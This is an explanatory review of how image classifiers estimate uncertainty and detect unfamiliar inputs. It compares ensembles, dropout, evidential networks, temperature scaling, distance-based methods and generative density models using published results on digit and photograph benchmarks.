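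Each of the four papers introduced a new method and found that it gave the most uncertain predictions on letters, or nearly so. Researchers often know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and may tune it more carefully. These experiments are good evidence that averaging can raise uncertainty on letters, but they don't establish a fixed ranking of ensembles, dropout and variational networks.

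### Networks trained without the digit 4

A network shown typeface letters could be responding to their style rather than their class. Leaving one digit out of training and using it as the unfamiliar class avoids this problem, because the new images then come from the same collection as the training images and have the same size and kind of pen stroke.

El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*, did this with the digit 4. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on the other nine digits, then measured entropy on the training digits, on the 4s and on Fashion-MNIST. Besides dropout and a deep ensemble, they tested a mixture density network, in which one network outputs several predictions and a weight for each, and their own method, an ensemble that learns how much weight to give each member. The figures are averages over ten runs:

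| Images | Mixture density network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Gaussian mixture ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training digits | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Withheld 4s | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.663 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.698 |

Entropy on the 4s was at least ten times as high as on the training digits, but still very low. A network that gives about 96% probability to one digit and the rest to another has an entropy of 0.18. On clothes and shoes the entropy was about 0.7, which is the entropy of an even split between two digits. The four methods hardly differed on either kind of unfamiliar image.

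El-Laham and colleagues regard this order as appropriate, with entropy lowest for the training digits, slightly higher for the unseen digit and highest for unrelated images. It is less satisfactory for detecting new classes, because neither a 4 nor a shoe belongs to any of the nine labels. The entropy seems to depend on how much an image looks like the training digits, and a 4 has a lot in common with a 9. This explanation also fits the ensemble's behaviour on the letter I.

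The averages don't show how the uncertainty was distributed. An entropy of 0.18 on every 4 would give the same average as an entropy of 0.7 on a quarter of them and almost none on the rest. In the second case, an entropy threshold could flag that quarter.

A more serious limitation is that, according to the formula in the paper, El-Laham and colleagues calculated the entropy of each sampled prediction separately and then averaged the entropies. This average, the expected entropy, leaves out the mutual information. It would be zero if, for an image of a 4, half of the networks assigned all the probability to 9 and the other half assigned it all to 6. The figures for the 4s are therefore a lower bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction.

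The withheld-4 test is well designed, but its published numbers show little about whether ensemble members disagree on an unseen digit, which may be the most useful thing to know. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared several ways to measure disagreement and other uncertainty from the same set of predictions, and found that mutual information worked best for detecting OOD inputs.

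### Evidential networks

Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, and all the methods described so far need several passes to classify one image. Evidential networks are designed to provide the same information in a single pass. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the best-known version in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018).

Instead of ten probabilities, the network outputs ten amounts of evidence, e₀ to e₉, none of them negative. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the ten parameters, the average probability of digit k is (eₖ + 1) / S, and Sensoy and colleagues use 10 / S as the measure of uncertainty. Some invented values show what this should achieve:

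| Image | Evidence for 4 | Evidence for 9 | S | Probability of 4 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| Digit between 4 and 9 | 45 | 45 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar letter | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |

For an ambiguous digit, the network outputs plenty of evidence but divides it between classes. It outputs none for a letter, so every digit gets a probability of 10% and the distribution is as wide as the method allows. Sensoy and colleagues tested their network on notMNIST using entropy curves and reported higher uncertainty on the letters than earlier methods gave.

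The weakness of the approach lies in how the network learns the amount of evidence. Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives

Σ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + Σ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (S + 1)

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, and p̄ₖ is the average probability of digit k. For given average probabilities, only the second sum depends on S, and it shrinks as S grows. More evidence therefore always lowers this loss, whether the training set contains ten similar digits or ten thousand. Sensoy and colleagues add a penalty on evidence for the wrong digits, but the designer chooses the strength of that penalty. Since the training images are all digits, no term in the loss directly requires low evidence on a letter.

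Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman developed this objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), arguing that minimising such a loss doesn't lead a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen and colleagues extended the criticism in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They found that, for a wide class of evidential methods, the supposed epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited training data, although by definition more data should reduce it.

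These objections concern what the uncertainty value means. Even without a sound interpretation, the value could still be used to detect unfamiliar images if it is higher on them than on familiar ones. Experiments can test whether this happens in practice.

### The same methods on photographs

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods using one software package and common test procedures, which reduces the problem of researchers testing their own methods. The benchmark uses colour photographs, not digits. Its networks classify images from either ImageNet or CIFAR-10, which has very small images in ten classes, and must distinguish them from near and far OOD photographs. The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over repeated runs.

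| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Variational network | 74.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Evidential network | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

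The deep ensemble beat the single network in all four tests, though only by 0.6 points on near images for ImageNet. The credal wrapper did better still. It also starts from an ensemble, but measures uncertainty from a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single average. Monte Carlo dropout was no better than the single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10, and the variational network did not beat the single network in any test. Dropout beat ensembles on notMNIST in 2019, but not on these photographs.

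The gain from ensembles on ImageNet may be underestimated. Hofman and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, whereas the original method relies on different random starting weights to make the networks' predictions differ. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, and that ensemble gained 2.9 points on near images.

On ImageNet, evidential methods were among the worst. The version by Sensoy and colleagues scored 3.6 points below the single network on far images. The posterior network, which bases its evidence on how dense the training data are around an image's internal features, was not far above chance. On CIFAR-10, both methods did better than the variational network. But a later, related method, the natural posterior network, had an AUROC of only 22.0% on far images for CIFAR-10, so it usually ranked the unfamiliar photographs as more certain than the familiar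 ones. Hofman and colleagues see the poor results of evidential methods as further support for the criticism by Bengs and others.

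## Rotated and shifted digits, where a right answer exists

A 3 rotated by thirty degrees is still a 3, even if the training data contain nothing like it, so researchers can measure a network's accuracy on rotated digits and compare it with the network's confidence. They cannot do this with a handwritten K, which has no correct label among the ten digits.

Many researchers want a network's confidence on letters to be as low as possible, but tilted digits have a right answer, so confidence on them should match accuracy. For example, if a network correctly classifies 95% of digits tilted by 15 degrees but only 40% of those tilted by 60 degrees, its average confidence should be about 95% at 15 degrees and 40% at 60 degrees.

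### A digit 1 turned step by step

In an early and well-known test, described in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained a LeNet on MNIST with a dropout rate of 50% before the last layer. They rotated an image of a 1 in steps to get 12 images, then passed each one through the network 100 times with dropout still on. For every pass, they plotted the logits and probabilities of the three highest-scoring digits.

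The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7, so it misread seven of the 12. On the first image, the logits for 1 were far above the others, and the network was confident. On the images labelled 5, the logits of different digits overlapped, and a digit's probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the pass. Gal and Ghahramani argue that accepting the label 5 in such a case would be unreasonable, and that a person should label the image instead.

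A simplified case with only two possible digits shows why the variation between passes matters. Suppose the logit for the 5 is 9 higher than the logit for the 7 in half of the passes and 3 lower in the other half. The average difference is 3, which would give the 5 a probability of 95% if it were the same in every pass. Averaging the probabilities from the passes gives only 52%.

The experiment shows that dropout can reveal uncertainty about a misread digit that a single pass might hide. It doesn't show how often this happens with other digits, or even with other 1s, and one image is too few to measure calibration. Gal and Ghahramani emphasise the uncertainty on the two rotations the network labelled 5, but say little about the five it labelled 7, which are just as wrong and would also need a warning.

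### Temperature scaling

A much cheaper way to correct a network's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all ten logits by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₀ / T) + exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₉ / T))

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. The digits keep the same ranking by probability, so the network's labels and accuracy don't change. Researchers choose the temperature T that minimises the usual training loss on labelled images kept out of training, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the calibration methods they tested, and often the most effective.

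The chosen temperature depends on how often the network is right at a given lead in the logits, and rotating the digits can change how often it is right. Suppose one digit leads each of the other nine by 7 logits, which gives a confidence of 99% at a temperature of 1. If the network is right on 99% of the upright digits with this lead, the temperature should stay at 1. If it is right on only 60% of the rotated digits with the same lead, lowering its confidence to 60% would require a temperature of about 2.7. Its confidence on those digits would still be 99%, because the temperature was chosen using upright digits. Using 2.7 for every image would make the network far too unsure about upright digits.

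### A comparison on rotated and translated digits

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested temperature scaling and several other methods on whole sets of digits. They rotated the MNIST test images by 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. In a separate test, they shifted the digits sideways by 2 to 14 pixels in steps of 2, and pixels that left one edge of the frame reappeared at the opposite edge.

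The network was a LeNet with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer. Ovadia and colleagues compared seven versions of it:

- an ordinary network
- the same kind of network with temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout
- an ensemble of ten networks
- a variational network
- a network with dropout only before its last layer
- a network with variational weights only in its last layer

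They averaged 300 passes for each method that uses random passes and ran the experiment ten times. They tuned the dropout rate, learning rate and batch size on 10,000 ordinary digits kept out of training. In the earlier comparisons on letters, the dropout rate could have been an arbitrary choice. A second, fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units gave similar trends.

Besides accuracy, Ovadia and colleagues measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

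Brier score = (p₀ − y₀)² + (p₁ − y₁)² + … + (p₉ − y₉)²

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. The formula printed in the paper also divides by the number of classes, but the reported scores are too large to have been divided this way. A lower score is better. A correct answer with full confidence scores 0, a probability of 10% for every digit scores 0.9, and a wrong answer with full confidence scores 2. A network that is always fully confident but misreads half of the digits averages 1.0, which is worse than if it had given every digit 10%.

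The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together, so a network cannot score well through calibration alone. A network that always gives each digit a probability of 10% is almost perfectly calibrated on MNIST, because about a tenth of the images belong to each class, but its predictions are useless and its Brier score is a poor 0.9.

Accuracy fell for every method as the rotation or translation grew, and it differed little between methods. Their Brier scores differed much more. The variational network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits, but under large shifts its Brier score was much better than every other method's. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test digits, but nearly every other method except the ordinary network had a better Brier score on shifted digits. Ovadia and colleagues present these digit results as curves, without a table of values.

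At a rotation of 60 degrees, they also measured each method's accuracy on images above a given confidence. The variational network was the least confident overall and the most accurate when its confidence was high, so it was confidently wrong much less often. This helps a user who acts only on confident answers, but it doesn't prove that the variational network is better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers. Lowering every confidence without changing their order would usually also raise accuracy above the threshold, because only the images the network was surest about would remain.

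The largest shifts are harder to interpret because the right answer becomes less certain. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a network that labels it 9 gives the answer most people would. Moving a centered digit 14 pixels, half the width of the frame, cuts it in two and leaves the halves at opposite edges. Results at small and moderate shifts are therefore better evidence about digits whose labels are still clear.

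Ovadia and colleagues then gave the same networks notMNIST letters. Most of the methods had very low entropy and high confidence on them. The variational network, which had been the least confident on rotated digits, again had higher entropy. This result also conflicts with the earlier comparisons on notMNIST, in which ensembles or other methods did better.

### The ranking on photographs

The ranking changed when Ovadia and colleagues moved from digits to photographs. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The table gives the expected calibration error across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

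| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational network | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
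| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |

Dropout and the ensemble had similar median errors on CIFAR-10, but the ensemble had a much lower upper-quartile error. The ensemble's size alone doesn't seem to explain this, because calibration under medium and heavy corruption didn't improve when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. Most of the gain from an ensemble came with the first five networks.

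On CIFAR-10, the variational network lost the lead it had on digits, but the two results are not exactly comparable. Because variational training is difficult in deep networks, Ovadia and colleagues gave only some of the CIFAR-10 network's layers variational weights and changed other parts of the design. They couldn't get the method to work well on ImageNet. They conclude that how methods rank on MNIST is a poor guide to how they rank on other data.

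Last-layer dropout was less uncertain than full dropout on shifted and unfamiliar data, probably because only the last step varies and every pass starts from the same features. If the earlier layers turn a rotated 3 into features typical of an 8, all the passes tend to favour the 8. The experiment with the rotated 1 also used dropout only before the last layer, so full dropout might have shown more uncertainty there.

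Later work supports the high ranking of ensembles. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as chest X-rays from different scanners and tissue samples stained by different protocols. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted images than single models, whichever calibration method the researchers used. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) followed the 2019 test procedure on CIFAR-10 and also found ensembles best, with a smaller gain from dropout. Neither study shows whether variational networks are best on digits, because both used other kinds of image and Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare Bayesian networks.

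The best method can still be badly calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.007 on ordinary test photographs (95.2% accuracy) to 0.206 on a harder set (57.5% accuracy). In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), ensembles removed only some of the error on satellite images partly hidden by clouds. A Gaussian-process output layer fitted by variational methods roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but didn't restore calibration either.

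Temperature scaling also remains weak on shifted images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a temperature fitted to clear images left the calibration error on cloudy ones essentially unchanged. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling and similar methods helped under mild corruption but could make calibration worse under severe corruption.

Roschewitz and colleagues made temperature scaling more robust for single models by adding photographs of unrelated textures to the images used to choose the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration on shifted images but worsened it on familiar images in several tasks. The textures probably push the temperature up, which lowers confidence on every image. With ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse, and fitting each model's temperature on ordinary images before averaging the predictions worked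 better.

### Recognising a tilted digit or flagging it

All these studies count a confident, correct answer to a shifted image as a success. An OOD detector, however, should flag a tilted 3 even when the network classifies it correctly. These two aims conflict when the detector relies on the network's own predictions.

Suppose a network gives every digit the same ten probabilities before and after a 15-degree tilt. It is then as accurate and well calibrated on the tilted digits as on the upright ones. But its confidence and entropy also stay the same, so neither can detect the tilt better than chance (an AUROC of 50%).

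Li and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, because researchers design networks to give stable predictions under covariate shift. A convolutional layer uses the same filters everywhere, so moving a digit moves the features it produces without otherwise changing them, apart from effects at the edges. Researchers also often train networks on tilted, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image, with the original labels. Li and colleagues write that using the resulting predictions to detect such changes is "directly at odds" with this design. They also found that training a network to be unsure about outside images made it less accurate on shifted ones.

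Real networks are only partly stable when digits are rotated or shifted. The convolutional layers of a LeNet feed into fully connected layers that have separate weights for each position, which helps explain why its accuracy fell when the digits moved sideways. Complete stability would be undesirable, because a network whose output was the same at every rotation couldn't distinguish a 6 from a 9.

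Li and colleagues recommend choosing deliberately between recognition and detection. Someone sorting mail by postcode mainly needs a warning when the network is likely to misread a digit, so confidence that matches accuracy is enough, even if it doesn't reveal a harmless tilt. Someone checking whether a scanner feeds paper in straight needs to know about the tilt itself and would do better to measure it directly. If the scanner also picks up letters of the alphabet, one confidence threshold may not be enough even for sorting mail, because the network could be equally confident about a tilted 7 that it reads correctly and a K that it labels 4.

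## Ambiguous digits confused with unfamiliar images

For a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9, a network should assign about 50% probability to each digit. If it assigns the same probabilities to a handwritten K, no entropy threshold can accept the scrawl and reject the K. MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so the experiments described so far hardly test this problem.

### Dirty-MNIST

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) generated ambiguous digits to test whether uncertainty estimates confuse them with unfamiliar images. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. They mixed the codes of two different digits and decoded the result. Mixing a 3 and an 8, for example, can produce a shape that could be either.

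An ensemble of ordinary MNIST networks supplied the labels. Each image got several labels, drawn at random according to the ensemble's probabilities, so an image with 60% for 3 and 40% for 8 would be labeled 3 about 60% of the time. Mukhoti and colleagues used the ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images, and kept images with a wide range of entropies in each class. The resulting set, Ambiguous-MNIST, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Together with the same number of ordinary digits, it forms Dirty-MNIST.

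In three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, entropy separated Fashion-MNIST clothing from the Dirty-MNIST test digits with an AUROC of 83% to 84%. Half of those test digits were ambiguous, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against the ambiguous and the ordinary digits. If entropy had ranked every item of clothing above every ordinary digit, an overall AUROC of 84% would mean only 68% against the ambiguous digits.

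All three networks were well calibrated on Dirty-MNIST, with errors of just over 2%, so their probabilities described the ambiguity quite accurately. Their high entropy on ambiguous digits was therefore appropriate, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Real handwriting may be harder to sort than the digits in Dirty-MNIST. The filter tends to remove images on which the ensemble's networks disagreed, so the dataset probably has fewer digits that are both ambiguous and unusual. It also has far more ambiguous digits than most collections would.

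Mukhoti and colleagues give a further reason to distrust a single network's entropy on unfamiliar images. Suppose an ensemble has the same predictive entropy on an ambiguous digit and on an unfamiliar shape, but its networks disagree more about the shape. The shape then has higher mutual information and therefore lower expected entropy, so at least one network has lower entropy on the shape than on the digit. In the earlier example, both models had an entropy of 0.056 on the unfamiliar shape and 0.693 on the ambiguous digit, so someone with only one of them would wrongly trust its answer for the shape.

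Mutual information should avoid this confusion, but in practice it does so imperfectly. Toure and Stephens (2026) note in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together, and that no current method makes them fully independent.

### Distance to class centres

Another approach is to stop relying on the ten probabilities and look at the network's features, the numbers it computes from an image just before the output layer. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, developed an early version called deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. It replaces the softmax with a distance to the centre of each class:

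Kₖ = exp(−dₖ² / (2σ²))

Here dₖ is the root-mean-square distance between the image's features, after a learned linear transformation, and the centre of class k. The length scale σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. During training, each centre follows a running average of its class's features. The loss is lower when the correct class has a high score and the others have low scores.

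A score is 1 at the centre of a class and approaches 0 far from it. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to sum to 1, so an image can score close to 0 for every class. DUQ labels an image with the highest-scoring class, and the lower that score is, the more uncertain the prediction.

The method fails if the network gives a letter the same features as a digit, which is called feature collapse. The loss applies only to training images, so it does not prevent this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a gradient penalty that keeps the summed scores sensitive, but not too sensitive, to changes in the pixels. They call the reasoning behind it speculative, because the penalty has no effect on changes at right angles to the gradient. A 28 by 28 pixel image can change in 784 independent directions, and at any given image only one lies along the gradient of the summed scores.

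In a test that reversed the usual roles, DUQ was trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the MNIST digits served as the unfamiliar images. DUQ's AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 84.3% for a single softmax network of the same design and 86.1% for an ensemble of five. Most of this gain came from the distance score, since DUQ without the penalty still reached 94.8%.

The penalty mattered more for photographs. It raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% when the training set was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. An ensemble of five networks did slightly better, at 93.3%. The penalty also lowered DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

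DUQ still confuses ambiguous digits with unfamiliar images. With σ = 0.1, a digit at a distance of 0.3 from the centres for both 4 and 9 scores only 0.011 for each, much like a letter that is far from every centre. The network can learn to place the centres of easily confused classes close together, which would raise these scores, but DUQ would still combine uncertainty from ambiguity and unfamiliarity into a single number. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to distinguish the two.

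### Separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which scores ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. It uses the ordinary softmax to measure ambiguity, and measures unfamiliarity by how rare an image's features are in the training data.

The first step is to constrain the network so that distances between images survive in the features. For any two images x₁ and x₂ with features f(x₁) and f(x₂), the aim is

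L × distance(x₁, x₂) ≤ distance(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ U × distance(x₁, x₂)

for fixed positive numbers L and U. The lower limit prevents different images from collapsing onto the same features. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the image from producing a large change in the features.

DDU does this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output g(x), so the block computes x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. If g multiplies that distance by at most c, with c < 1, the block multiplies it by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c.

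The experiments did not meet this condition, because Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit on the weights to 3 after cross-validation. With a limit above 1, the argument no longer guarantees that different images keep different features, so experiments have to test whether they do.

The second step comes after training. DDU passes the training images through the network once and calculates the mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ of the features for each digit. These define one Gaussian per digit, and the density of a feature vector z is

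q(z) = π₀ N(z; μ₀, Σ₀) + … + π₉ N(z; μ₉, Σ₉)

where πₖ is the share of training images labelled k. This step needs no unfamiliar images.

To judge a new image, a user first checks its density. If the density is low, the image is unfamiliar and the user should ignore its entropy. If the density is high, the entropy indicates whether the digit is clear or ambiguous. Density can't be used to tell clear digits from ambiguous ones because their densities overlap.

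The table gives the AUROCs of the two scores for distinguishing Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, in percent.

| Network | Entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23 | 71.41 |
| VGG-16 | 84.04 | 89.01 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 83.01 | 99.91 |

Feature density was almost perfect with the constrained network but worse than entropy with LeNet. Gaussians fitted to the features are therefore little use if those features no longer distinguish clothes from digits. The three networks also differ in size and design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

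Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Feature density in a residual network detected these images with an AUROC of 96.1% without spectral normalisation and 97.9% with it. In VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the AUROCs were 89.3% and 89.6%. They suggest that residual connections may matter more than spectral normalisation.

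They also used the scores to choose which images a person should label next. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time from a pool of about 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they chose the images with the highest entropy, the network's test accuracy never rose above about 50%. Ambiguous digits have high entropy but are of little use for training. When they chose by feature density, accuracy reached 70% at 240 labelled images. DUQ did much worse than DDU, as would be expected because it confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. Choosing by an ensemble's mutual information worked well.

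DDU remains in use. Hofman and colleagues include both DDU and DUQ in their 2026 software package and describe DDU's constraint as preserving distances only approximately.

### Features that ignore what makes a letter different

Clothes look little like digits, so the 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST doesn't show that feature density would detect letters. Li and colleagues argue that no score based on an ordinary classifier can reliably detect unfamiliar images. Confidence and entropy measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which of the known labels is right. Detection requires OOD uncertainty, or doubt about whether the image comes from the training distribution. An image can have high uncertainty of either kind and low uncertainty of the other.

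Some photographs in ImageNet contain objects from several of its classes, so more than one label is correct. These photographs are in-distribution, but networks have high label uncertainty on them, much like a digit network on a shape between 4 and 9. Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Li and colleagues deliberately chose the ImageNet photographs with the most ambiguous labels, and the scores separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD better.

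The opposite error explains why ImageNet networks are barely better than chance at detecting the striped textures mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues found that the networks assign very high confidence to many striped images because these images fall far from the boundary between any two classes.

In a simpler example, a LeNet trained only to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with a spread of confidence almost identical to that for real trucks. Its training had not required it to learn what a dog looks like.

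DDU's feature density would avoid these errors only if the features of familiar and unfamiliar images differed. Li and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showing it images of dogs. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Li and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to density under a Gaussian. It is the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features. The distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

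The three-class network is an extreme case, because dogs resemble cats and a few features are enough to separate training images into only three classes. The network seems to have been an ordinary ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, so the experiment does not test DDU directly. But it did have residual connections, and these alone did not keep the features of cats and dogs apart.

Likewise, a network trained on digits must learn features that separate the ten digits from one another, but these features need not separate digits from letters. For example, a person might tell a lowercase b from a 6 by its straight stem. If the lower loop is enough to distinguish a 6 from every other digit, the network may not record whether the stem is straight, and would then give the b and the 6 nearly the same features. Any score calculated from those features, including the distance, density and entropy,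 would also be nearly the same. None of these experiments measures how often this happens with handwritten letters.

van Amersfoort and colleagues recognised the problem in 2020 and illustrated it with two input values, both usually close to zero. The correct label depends almost entirely on the sign of the first, so a classifier can ignore the second. Suppose the next input is (1, 1000). If the second value is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training labels can't settle which case applies.

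Forcing the features to keep every difference between images isn't a complete solution either, because it can make classification harder. A 3 moved a few pixels to one side keeps its label but can differ from the original in many pixels, and a network that preserves pixel distances must preserve this difference too.

Detection also depends on which features the detector uses. Li and colleagues improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, but they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions. The directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others. Combining feature scores with confidence helped on only some sets.

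### Benchmark results and larger networks

Feature methods have achieved good results on many standard tests. After training on CIFAR-10, DDU used only one network and matched an ensemble of five at detecting house numbers (AUROC of 97.9% against 97.7%). It was also close to the ensemble on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from 100 other classes (91.3% against 92.1%). *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) separately compared DDU with ensembles on house numbers and reported 89.6% for DDU and 82.9% for ensembles. It also reports that DUQ was difficult to train on larger datasets.

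These results are evidence that features often contain useful information about unfamiliar images. The argument from label uncertainty doesn't predict how often this happens, because a network may learn more than the minimum needed to separate its classes. The results were much weaker on ImageNet-O, a set chosen to be difficult for classifiers trained on ImageNet. DDU's AUROC there was 59% for one residual network and 63% for a wider one, compared with about 50% for entropy.

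Larger networks trained on more varied data also narrow the gap. When Li and colleagues tested confidence on ImageNet-OOD, the false-positive rate at 95% was 83% for a ResNet-18 and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. Using the largest logit as the score instead of confidence lowered the larger network's rate to 45%.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much error would remain with the best possible use of the features. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but that may be too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate the features with a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

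Some of the improvement also comes from the test images being less unfamiliar to the networks. Several of the best networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the ImageNet-OOD photographs come from. Similarly, a digit network first trained on many alphabets would probably have features that distinguish a b from a 6, but letters would no longer be unfamiliar inputs.

### Modelling the pixels directly

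A generative model seems to avoid the problem because it learns the distribution of the images, not just the differences between classes. It assigns a probability density p(x) to each image x, so a user could in principle reject low-density images before the digit network classifies them.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that turns an image into simple random noise through reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's density exactly. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST and measured the average number of bits per pixel for each set, where a lower number means a higher density:

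| Images | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, training | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| MNIST, test | 1.833 |

The model gave the digits a higher density than the clothes it was trained on. The difference of 1.125 bits per pixel adds up to 882 bits over 784 pixels, so a digit's density was on average about 2⁸⁸² times as high. The whole distribution of digit densities was shifted upwards, so the difference did not come from a few unusual images. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

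Nalisnick and colleagues got a similar result with photographs. A model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 test images, but a model trained on house numbers did not do the same for CIFAR-10 images. The researchers attribute this difference to the average and variance of the pixels in each set and to the shape of the model's density.

Density can mislead in this way even when the model is exactly right. Suppose all 784 pixel values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density has every pixel at 0, and its density is e³⁹² times that of a typical image. But nearly all draws lie at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784) from that image, because there are vastly more possible images at that distance than close to it. A set of plain images with little variation can therefore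 have a higher density than the training data. MNIST digits are mostly uniform background, so they may have high densities for a similar reason.

One response is to reject atypical images, even if their density is high. Li and colleagues object that whether an image counts as typical depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. For example, the all-zero image is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its pixels, which should be close to 0.

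Density also depends on how a computer records the image. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the computer stores the square of the brightness instead, a pixel with a brightness of 0.1 has a density of 5, and one with a brightness of 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The darker pixel now seems nine times as likely as the brighter one, although the images are the same.

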